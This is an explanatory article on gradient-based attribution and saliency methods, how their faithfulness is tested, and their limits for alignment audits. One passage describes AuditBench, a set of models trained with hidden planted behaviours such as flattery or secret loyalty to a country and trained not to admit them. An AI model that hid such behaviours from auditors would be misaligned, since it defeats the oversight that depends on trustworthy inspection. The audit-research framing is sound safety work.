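# Attributing and auditing neural network behaviour with forward and backward passes

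## What forward and backward passes compute, and what attribution takes from them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or text, and computes an output through a long series of simple operations. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every operation, but a large network performs billions of them, and listing them all does not explain why it produced one output and not another.

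Attribution methods try to explain a network's output by scoring parts of the input, values inside the network, or training examples. Each score is meant to reflect how much that item contributed to the output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines input attribution as a function that takes a network and an input with *d* features and returns *d* importance scores. It adds that this definition barely constrains the scores, since there are *d* unknowns and only one prediction to determine them, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit.

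Many attribution methods compute their scores from a neural network's forward and backward passes. The forward pass produces the output, and the backward pass produces the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights. Both take little compute, which makes these methods attractive to people who check AI systems for unwanted behaviour. It is much less clear whether the methods can help them find behaviour that nobody has described in advance.

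### The forward pass

A forward pass turns an input into an output, layer by layer. For example, a tiny network with inputs a and b and output y might compute y = ReLU(2a − b). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With a = 3 and b = 1, the forward pass first computes s = 2a − b = 5 and then y = ReLU(5) = 5. Intermediate values like s are called activations.

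A language model performs the same kind of computation with many more steps. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Dozens of layers then transform these lists. Finally, a matrix multiplication turns the final list at the last position into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

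### The backward pass

A backward pass starts from one chosen number and computes how fast that number would change if each earlier value changed slightly. These rates make up the gradient.

In the small example, the chosen number is y, and its gradient with respect to itself is 1. ReLU has slope 1 wherever its input is positive, and s is 5, so the gradient for s is also 1. Increasing a raises s by twice as much, and increasing b lowers s by the same amount as the increase, so the gradients for a and b are 2 and −1. This calculation applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs. The step through ReLU depends on the value of s, which is why the computer has to store the activations from the forward pass or compute them again, as *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) explains.

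A value often feeds into several later ones, and the backward pass then adds up the gradient contributions from each route. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through the function ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The gradient for x₂ is about 1.72, the sum of 2 from the product (the value of x₁) and −cos 5, about −0.28, from the sine. The same backward pass also gives the gradient for x₁, which is 5.5, the sum of 0.5 from the logarithm and 5 from the product.

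In general, if $\bar{u}_j$ is the gradient for the value $u_j$, then

$$\bar{u}_j = \sum_i \bar{u}_i \, \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial u_j},$$

where the sum runs over the values that the network computes directly from $u_j$. One could reach the same answer by multiplying the slopes along every path from $u_j$ to the output and adding the products. But the effort typically grows exponentially with the depth of the computation, as Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, points out. The backward pass finishes each gradient once and reuses it for everything further back.

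### What it costs

Every operation in the forward pass has one counterpart in the backward pass, which takes at most a fixed multiple of the original's computation. So computing the gradient of one number takes a small multiple of the computation needed for the number itself, however many inputs there are. Griewank calls this the cheap gradient principle. Estimates of the multiple depend on what one counts. Baydin and colleagues give a guaranteed upper bound of 6 and a typical value of 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about 4 to 5 in many cases.

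Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI (2021) counted the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. A typical layer does one in the forward pass. During training it does two in the backward pass, one to carry the gradient back to the layer's inputs and one to get the gradient for its weights. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Attribution to inputs or activations can skip the weight gradients, which brings the ratio down to roughly one to one. In practice it can be lower still. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.069 seconds forward and 0.027 seconds backward for one example on a single graphics card, with the weight gradients switched off.

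The alternative is to intervene, which means changing an input or activation and running the forward pass again. An ablation is an intervention that replaces the value with zero, an average or some other stand-in. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, describes the simplest version for text: remove one token, run the model, record how far the probability of the output falls, and restore the token before removing the next. This takes 1,000 extra forward passes for a text of 1,000 tokens, whereas one backward pass estimates the effect of every token and of every activation between the tokens and the output.

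The backward pass needs storage that grows with the number of operations in the forward pass, unless the computer recomputes some of them. It is also efficient only for a single output number. Griewank stresses that there is no efficient way to get the gradients of many outputs at once. In general, a network with a thousand outputs needs about a thousand times the work, so someone has to choose one number before the backward pass can begin.

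### The same gradient, used in two ways

In training, the chosen number is the loss, which measures how far the network's output lies from the desired one. The backward pass gives the gradient of the loss for every weight, and the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

with a small step size η. Then it runs both passes again from the new position. A gradient is only accurate close to the point where the program computed it, but the steps are small and the next gradient takes account of where the last step actually led.

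Attribution keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient of a chosen score with respect to the inputs or activations. It uses that gradient once to predict the effect of a large change, usually removing an input completely. No later step corrects a wrong prediction, so a computation designed for training may not suit attribution. Influence functions, which trace an output to training data, use weight gradients but face a similar difficulty.

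Gradients were used this way before they became well known in machine learning. According to Griewank, Seppo Linnainmaa came up with the backward pass in 1970 to estimate how rounding errors in the middle of a calculation affect its result. If each intermediate value $u_i$ is off by a small amount $\delta_i$, the result is off by about $\sum_i \bar{u}_i \delta_i$. This is a form of attribution, since each term is one intermediate value's share of the error. The approximation was reliable for this purpose because rounding errors are tiny.

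In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky wanted to know which units of a network they could delete. Measuring this directly meant running the whole training set once for every unit, so they estimated it instead. They gave each unit a coefficient, with 1 for normal operation and 0 for deletion, and computed the slope of the error at 1. They then took the risk of assuming that the slope stayed the same all the way down to 0. Their estimate picked out the right units in several small problems. In one, a network received seven features of a toy train but needed only two. Removing the inputs with the lowest estimated relevance left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, compared with an expected 9.5% of runs when removing inputs at random.

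### Gradient × input

The dial amounts to multiplying the gradient by the value, and the same formula follows from a Taylor expansion. For a small change Δ in the inputs x of a function f,

$$f(x + \Delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta_i .$$

Now choose the change that carries each input $x_i$ to a baseline $x'_i$, a reference value that stands for the input's absence. Then $\Delta_i = x'_i - x_i$, and rearranging gives

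$$f(x) - f(x') \approx \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each term on the right is the gradient × input score of one input. When the baseline is zero, this is the gradient multiplied by the input. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) both identify the score with this first-order term. The same holds when the $x_i$ are activations.

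Multiplying the gradient by the input (gradient × input) estimates how much each input contributes to the present result, whereas the gradient alone indicates which input to change next. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments that grow into a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the total and the second for $10,000.

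That example is linear, so the estimate is exact. The small network from earlier is not. At a = 3 and b = 1 the gradients are 2 and −1, and the scores are therefore 3 × 2 = 6 for a and 1 × (−1) = −1 for b. Ablation shows how good these predictions are:

| Set to zero | Predicted drop in y | Actual drop in y |
|---|---|---|
| b only | −1 | −1 (y rises from 5 to 6) |
| a only | 6 | 5 (y falls from 5 to 0) |
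| a and b | 5 | 5 (y falls from 5 to 0) |

The prediction for b is right, but the one for a is too large. As a falls from 3, y falls at twice the rate until a reaches 0.5, where 2a − b is zero. Below that point ReLU is flat, so y stops falling. Ancona and colleagues express the true effect of removing one input as the input times its *average* gradient between its starting value and zero. For a, that average is 5/3, so the effect is 3 × 5/3 = 5. Gradient × input uses the gradient at the starting point, 2, over the whole range.

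For smooth functions, the missing part consists of the higher-order terms of the Taylor series. For ReLU, adding more terms would still give 6, because all the higher derivatives at a = 3 are zero. The derivatives at 3 contain no information about the bend at 0.5.

The score can also be too low. Suppose a = 0.4 and b = 1. Then 2a − b is −0.2, y is 0, and both gradients are 0, so both scores are 0. Yet setting b to zero raises y to 0.8, so b was holding the output down despite its score of 0. An auditor would probably find this worse than the first error, since an exaggerated score at least draws attention to something that matters. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, are one attempted fix.

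Even when ablations are run rather than estimated, the effects of ablating inputs one at a time may not add up to the effect of ablating them together. Ablating a alone lowers y by 5 and ablating b alone raises it by 1, for a total drop of 4, but ablating both lowers y by 5. One number per input cannot capture how inputs act together. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare, including one-at-a-time ablation, predicts the effect of removing every possible group of inputs unless the network behaves linearly.

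How much this matters depends on the network. Ancona and colleagues removed random groups of inputs from several networks and compared the change in output with the sum of the removed inputs' scores. For a shallow network that judged film reviews, all the methods agreed and predicted the changes almost perfectly, because the network was nearly linear. For Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the gradient-based methods were often wrong even about whether an input raised or lowered the output. So a method's good results on a small network are only weak evidence that it will work on a large one.

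*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a smooth enough network, any method with three commonly desired properties equals gradient × input plus a remainder. The properties are that the scores add up to the change in output, that irrelevant inputs score zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores. The remainder is zero for a linear network but may be large for a strongly curved one, so the theorem allows methods with all three properties to give different scores.

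### Choosing the score

The backward pass starts from a single number, and different choices of that number lead to different explanations of the same forward pass. The training loss, though the obvious choice, can be a poor one. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with four inputs, A to D, to switch on when A and B were both on, or when all four were off. One hidden unit learned the A-and-B rule, which gives the right output for fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs, and the other learned the exception that covers the remaining input.

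Under the ordinary squared error, relevance was slightly higher for the exception (0.033) than for the rule (0.029). The slope of the squared error shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target. The network had learned the fifteen ordinary cases well, so they contributed almost nothing to the gradient, and the one harder case dominated it. Under the absolute error, whose slope does not shrink, the rule scored 1.49 and the exception 0.17. The final method used separate backward passes, one from the squared error to train the weights and another from the absolute error to measure relevance.

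Liu and colleagues offer three scores for language models. Each score uses a direction v in the space of h, the model's final vector at the last position, from which it computes the logits. One backward pass from v · h gives the gradient of that number with respect to each input token's embedding, and the length of this gradient is the token's influence. Unlike gradient × input, this measure has no sign and doesn't multiply the gradient by the token's embedding. It describes only the effect of small changes.

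Semantic Scope uses the logit of one target word as its score, so the score changes with the target word even when the prompt stays the same. Given one prompt about a person's background, Llama 3.2 predicted "liberal" largely because of the token "Columbia" and "conservative" because of "the South".

Fisher Scope is for cases where no single predicted word is the right one to explain. It uses the direction in which a small change to h most alters the whole predicted distribution. Liu and colleagues applied it to a translation of Dante's *Inferno*. For "mondo", the model predicted "world" with high confidence, and the influence came mainly from "mondo" itself. For a phrase with no word-by-word English equivalent, the model spread its probability over several wordings, and the influence came from several source words.

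Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence, using the length of h as the score. The logits are proportional to this length, so a longer h gives a more sharply peaked distribution. When the model continued a chaotic but recurring series of numbers, its confidence depended on earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. For a random walk, which has no such patterns, its confidence depended mostly on the latest values.

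### Checking the scores

None of this shows that the scores are right. The usual way to check their faithfulness, the degree to which they match what the network actually computes, is to intervene. Liu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the 5%, 10% and 20% highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. On LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on distant context, their summary figure for the smallest Llama model (more negative is better) was −0.26 for randomly chosen tokens, −1.28 for gradient × input, −1.30 for Semantic Scope and −1.32 for each of the other two methods.

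So all of these gradients find important tokens far more reliably than chance, and the differences between them are small. The order of the methods also changes from model to model. On both Qwen models, Semantic Scope did slightly worse than gradient × input. The strong results for Fisher and Temperature Scope are more surprising, because neither uses the correct word that the test is about. But the test only measures how well a method ranks tokens. A method can put the right tokens at the top and still be far off about the effect of removing any one of them, as with the 6 that should have been a 5.

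This check can be hard to interpret because a text with missing words, or an embedding full of zeros, may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Wang and colleagues note that when the prediction then changes, it is hard to tell whether the missing information or the damaged input caused it. Replacing a value with a realistic alternative can help. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "France" has a high score, Bau Lab suggests changing "France" to "Italy" and seeing whether the answer becomes "Rome". Activation patching applies the same idea to values inside the network.

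Attribution inside the network also requires choosing what to score. A single activation often has no clear meaning, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a sum of learned directions, with only a few active at a time. Each direction is an SAE latent, and ideally it corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. The activations are then approximately $\sum_j c_j d_j$, where $c_j$ is the strength of latent j and $d_j$ is its direction. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to those activations, the chain rule gives latent j a gradient × input score of $c_j\,(g \cdot d_j)$. Any part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce belongs to no latent and so has no label.

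### Two tasks for an auditor

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether a model has undesired behaviours or objectives. Attribution could serve it in two quite different situations.

Sometimes the auditor has already seen the behaviour and wants to explain it. Bau Lab gives a harmless example, a model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". The obvious score here is the logit of "are". If "cabinets" has a high attribution, the model has probably matched the verb to the wrong noun. The auditor can change "cabinets" to "cabinet" and see whether the error goes away.

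In other cases nobody has seen the behaviour yet. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models for practising this kind of audit. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a particular country, and was trained not to admit it. The auditor knows only that the model has a planted behaviour, so there is no wrong word to start a backward pass from.

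The auditor could still attribute ordinary answers and look for contributors that seem out of place, such as a latent for one government that scores highly in an answer about shipping costs. Such a latent would be worth testing with an intervention. But attribution can only score activations from forward passes that someone has run. If the loyalty only affects answers about one country and nobody asks about that country, the activations behind it may never appear.

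## Testing saliency maps by randomising weights and deleting pixels

Much of the early testing of attribution methods used image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into classes such as "panda" or "espresso". For these networks, attribution gives every pixel a score, and a saliency map displays those scores as an image. Someone who already knows where the panda is will find almost any map that outlines it convincing, whether or not the network used those pixels. An auditor looking for unknown behaviour has even less to check a map against, so it is especially important to know whether the map depends on the network at all.

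### Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and GradCAM

The simplest saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced in 2013, is the gradient of one class's logit with respect to the pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, and researchers usually add up the absolute values of their gradients. The map takes one backward pass and shows where a slight change to the image would alter the logit most, but it tends to look very noisy.

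SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of many slightly altered copies of the image:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{M(x + \varepsilon_1) + M(x + \varepsilon_2) + \dots + M(x + \varepsilon_N)}{N}.$$

Here M(x) is the ordinary saliency map of an image x, and each ε is a new sample of normally distributed noise. This takes N backward passes instead of one.

GradCAM works further up the network. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter k produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid of activations that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. GradCAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the logit S over the Z positions of each grid, and uses that average as the filter's weight:

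$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

This is close to gradient × input for activations, except that every position shares the same averaged gradient. The grid can be as coarse as 7 by 7, so GradCAM highlights a region of the image and doesn't trace outlines.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

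All three methods use true gradients. Other methods change the backward pass, mostly at the ReLUs, and produce much cleaner pictures. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) compare their rules in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. Let y be a ReLU's input in the forward pass, and R the gradient that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. The ordinary gradient passes R on if y is positive. DeconvNet, an older method, passes R on if R is positive, regardless of y. Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both are positive.

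| y | R | Ordinary gradient passes on | DeconvNet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row matters most because its negative R means that raising this activation would lower the logit, and guided backpropagation discards that information at every ReLU.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't pass gradients down. It starts with the value of the logit, calls this relevance, and divides it among the units of each lower layer in turn. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, compare several versions. Under the basic rule, a unit shares out its relevance in proportion to what each input contributed, which is the input's value times its weight. At a ReLU the relevance goes straight through, whatever the signs of y and R. (A ReLU with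 a negative y has an output of zero. It contributes nothing to the layer above, so no relevance reaches it in the first place.)

In the small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(2a − b), the inputs a = 3 and b = 1 contribute 6 and −1 to the output of 5, so a receives a score of 6 and b a score of −1. Gradient × input gives the same scores. The two methods agree in general for networks made of ReLUs, max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring activations) and linear layers without added constants.

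The popular z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions, so a receives all 5 and b receives 0, even though removing b would raise the output to 6. Like guided backpropagation, the rule discards evidence against the output.

### Randomising the weights

A trained network's weights hold everything it has learned. If replacing them with random numbers leaves a saliency map unchanged, the map can't explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into a set of tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

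Cascading randomisation starts with the layer that computes the logits and works down towards the image, randomising one more block of layers at each step and drawing a new map each time. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. A separate test randomised a single layer and left the others intact, to show which layers a map depended on.

They also shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until these matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If shuffling the diagnoses for a set of CT scans left the maps unchanged, we could learn nothing from the maps about how scans relate to diagnoses.

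Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using four measures. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, one on the signed scores and one on their absolute values, which check whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The fourth is the correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in a picture. Unrelated random maps score close to zero on all four.

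The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, since their maps changed along with the network. SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by GradCAM's. Their maps hardly changed under cascading or single-layer randomisation. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture with trained weights as with random ones. Shuffled labels did alter its maps of digits, but most of the digit still had positive scores, as a viewer would expect from a working network.

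Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple image-processing program that involves no network at all, produces strikingly similar pictures.

Part of this result came from a bug in the 2018 code. Sixt and colleagues found that it kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers changed, so the published pictures for heavily randomised networks probably make the failure look worse than it was. But Sixt and colleagues confirmed the main finding in their own tests, where randomising the last layer, which decides between the classes, left the map unchanged.

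### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues worked out the reason for a simple case, a network with one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a layer of random output weights. Consider one small patch p of the image. Filter i has weights $w_i$, and its activation feeds into the logit with weight $V_i$. Guided backpropagation gives the patch the map

$$\sum_i \max(V_i, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot p > 0],$$

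up to a scaling factor. The last term is 1 for filters that respond to the patch and 0 for the rest.

The filters point in random directions, and the last term keeps only those within 90 degrees of p. Their components perpendicular to p cancel on average, so with enough filters the sum is roughly a multiple of the patch p. Putting the patches back together gives the original image, whichever logit the backward pass started from.

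The ordinary gradient has $V_i$ in place of max($V_i$, 0). Since $V_i$ is negative as often as it is positive, the sum averages out and leaves noise, which is the correct result for a random network. Guided backpropagation produces a picture because it removes the negative terms that would have cancelled the picture out.

Redrawing the image is easy when each filter covers only a small patch. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. When every unit was connected to the whole image, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 small filters.

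Unlike random filters, many trained filters respond only to edges or other specific patterns. Patches without those patterns drop out, so the map becomes a partial copy of the image, often with the background missing. It's easy to mistake this for evidence that the network relies on the object. But when Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, another image classifier, and randomised the layers after them, the map stayed almost the same. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided map hardly changed.

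LRP with the z⁺ rule becomes insensitive to the class in another way. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and long products of such matrices push all relevance vectors towards the same direction. Suppose each layer has two units, and every unit passes 60% of its relevance to the one directly below and 40% to the other. After three layers, relevance that starts entirely on the left-hand unit is split 50.4 to 49.6, compared with 49.6 to 50.4 if it starts on the right, so the starting unit has almost no effect on the result.

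Sixt and colleagues found this in real networks. On VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical for the same photograph. For methods with this fault, the maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. A common remedy applies the basic LRP rule in the final layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in earlier layers. With this remedy, the VGG-16 maps did change with the weights, but mainly in the strength of whole regions, while the finer details stayed the same.

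Of the methods that modify the backward-pass rules, only DeepLIFT produced maps that depended on the class. It passes down differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. Most ImageNet photographs show a single object, which helps to explain why so few people had noticed that the other methods' maps did not depend on the class.

A later paper, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), argues that these maps represent the input information used in a decision and shouldn't be read as scores. If so, a guided map might show an auditor which parts of an image get through the network's filters, but it wouldn't show whether those parts counted for or against a class.

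### Why integrated gradients looked unchanged

Adebayo and colleagues found that integrated gradients and gradient × input maps of a bird still looked like the bird after they had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. The maps also stayed similar to the originals when measured by SSIM, edge histograms and the rank correlation of absolute values, but the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

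Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, though integrated gradients use the average gradient and the input's difference from the baseline. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the baseline is black. With random gradients of 1, −2, 1 and −1, the scores are 0, 0, 0.9 and −0.8. With another random set, −1, 1, −2 and 1, they are 0, 0, −1.8 and 0.8. Either way, the black pixels score zero and the bright ones stand out, so the shape is still visible. The signs are meaningless because they come from the random gradients. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied whole images by random vectors and found that the image's structure dominated the product.

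Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication to measure its effect. Without it, the SSIM of integrated gradients on Inception after randomisation was only about half as high, and the maps looked random from the third step onwards. But the signed rank correlation was near zero after the first step, with or without the multiplication. Whether integrated gradients pass this test therefore depends on the similarity measure.

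The signed measure seems better for an auditor. A feature that pushes a model towards a harmful answer can have a score of the same size as one that pushes it away, and confusing the two would mislead the investigation.

The same paper repeated the test on a language model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Integrated gradients changed clearly under randomisation, even with the multiplication. A token's score is the sum over the many numbers in its embedding, which have no visible shape to preserve. Image results, good or bad, may therefore be a poor guide to language models.

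### How much a pass or a fail means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of the weight-randomisation test also depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that highlights the digit is probably right for a trained network, and a random network may well produce a similar map. The similarity could then come from the images, in which case it would not show whether the method works.

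Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right map should look different from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise which shape, if any, had been added. In another, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

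This is a fair objection to ruling out a method because of its results on MNIST, but a weaker defence of guided backpropagation. The evidence consists of example maps comparing whole networks, and training on such a task changes the early filters, which guided backpropagation does respond to. The mathematical analysis by Nie and colleagues and the experiments that randomised only the later layers separately support the finding that guided backpropagation ignores those layers.

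Passing the randomisation test proves very little about whether a method's scores are right. If a method passes, reversing the sign of all its scores produces another method that passes equally well, even though every score is now the opposite of what it should be. The plain gradient would also pass because it depends on the weights, but in the small network at a = 0.4 and b = 1, it is 0 for b and so misses b's effect in holding the output down. A randomisation test can expose a method that ignores the network, but checking whether the scores are right requires an intervention.

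### Deleting pixels and words

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the network's output for the class falls. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. One can also remove the lowest-scoring pixels first, and the output should then stay high until many pixels are gone.

For text, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top-scoring words are deleted, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. The two can disagree about a word's importance. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either is enough for a positive verdict, the verdict stays positive whether "superb" is deleted or is the only word kept, so "superb" looks unimportant by comprehensiveness but important by sufficiency. The paper also lists a measure of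 whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Methods designed to satisfy this pass automatically, even if they divide the total wrongly.

The main objection to deletion tests, for images as for text, is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Blacking out pixels leaves holes with sharp edges, and a saliency method could score well just by choosing pixels whose removal disrupts the network.

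ROAR ("remove and retrain"), introduced by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, removes the top-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network has learned from images with missing pixels, a loss of accuracy should mean that those pixels carried useful information. According to Sixt and colleagues, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly on ROAR, and both did worse than choosing pixels at random.

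It isn't clear how much of this poor result is due to the saliency methods. Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it means testing a different network. If the original classifier recognised buses by their wheels, a correct map would mark the wheels. Once those were deleted, a new network could learn to use the windows instead, and accuracy would barely fall. The deletions could also reveal the class, because removing a bus along its outline leaves a bus-shaped hole. ROAR tests whether the marked pixels hold information that a new network can't get elsewhere, but an auditor usually wants to know what the existing network used.

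Researchers working on language models have tried soft deletion, which treats each word's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word and replaces the embeddings of the dropped words with zeros. Soft-NS measures how much of the model's original output distribution is preserved after this deletion, relative to a completely blank input.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that Soft-NS rewards methods for giving words high scores overall. Doubling every word's score (as long as none exceeds 1) leaves the ranking unchanged but keeps twice as many words. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a Soft-NS of 0.132. The established methods kept between 8 and 21 words and reached between 0.032 and 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method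 beat random scores, reaching 0.138 while keeping 62 words.

Their correction raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word is the same for all methods. With this correction, random scores came last on average on both models they tested. The correction helped less on the companion measure, which removes the important words instead of keeping them. There, random scores still beat at least two established methods on each model, including the plain gradient on one model. The zeroing test by Liu and colleagues, described in the previous section, doesn't have the original bias because it removed the same share of tokens for every method.

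### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions, because it tested so many small areas that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

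The paper recommends running every analysis on randomised copies of the network as well. With B random copies, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that fit at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty randomised copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. The text already contained the sentiment information, and the random layers did not destroy it.

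For attribution, the paper suggests measuring fit by how well the scores correlate with the effects of real interventions. Comparing this correlation between trained and random networks can make a good method look bad, because a good method should predict interventions on both equally well. For example, gradient × input is exactly right for any linear network, trained or random, so it would never score higher on the trained network than on its random copies. The correlation itself is the evidence of faithfulness, while the comparison shows whether an explanation depends on what the network learned.

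According to the paper, a more serious problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. In its example, two internal units A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Ablating either unit alone doesn't change the output, so someone who tests only by ablation can conclude that the network works through A alone, through B alone, or through both. But if X is 0, setting either unit to 1 switches the output to 1. An explanation based on one unit alone fails to predict the switch when the other unit is set to 1, so only the explanation with both units fits the results. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible explanations.

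These standards are meant for testing claims, and the paper exempts exploratory work that only aims to generate hypotheses. An auditor searching for unknown behaviour starts with exploratory work. A saliency map that is often wrong could still be useful if it sometimes points to something real and each lead is quick to check. But the auditor would need to know how many false leads to expect, and could estimate this by running the same search on a network known to be harmless.

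### Training models to have faithful attributions

Most of these difficulties arise because the network was not trained for attribution. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs (2026) propose changing the training. They define scores as faithful when the scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance and the intervention produces a state that occurred in training.

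Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, learns by filling in text in which a mask token has replaced some of the words. Masking a word therefore gives the model a kind of input it saw in training, which addresses the main objection to deletion. A word's score is the drop in the output's logit when the mask replaces that word. Because the score directly measures the effect of this intervention, it is correct by definition for a single word, but it requires an extra forward pass. The effect of masking several words together can still differ from the sum of their scores.

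The model also sends its predictions through a layer of concepts with human-readable labels. Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 of them and labelled the training text automatically. The logit of a word y is then exactly

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept c and $\rho(y)$ is a remainder that belongs to no concept. Because this last step is a simple sum, removing a concept's contribution changes the logit by precisely the predicted amount. No gradient has to stand in for a large change.

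The method appears to reduce capability only modestly. Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark results within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. But the method has to be part of the training, so an auditor who receives an ordinary model can't use it.

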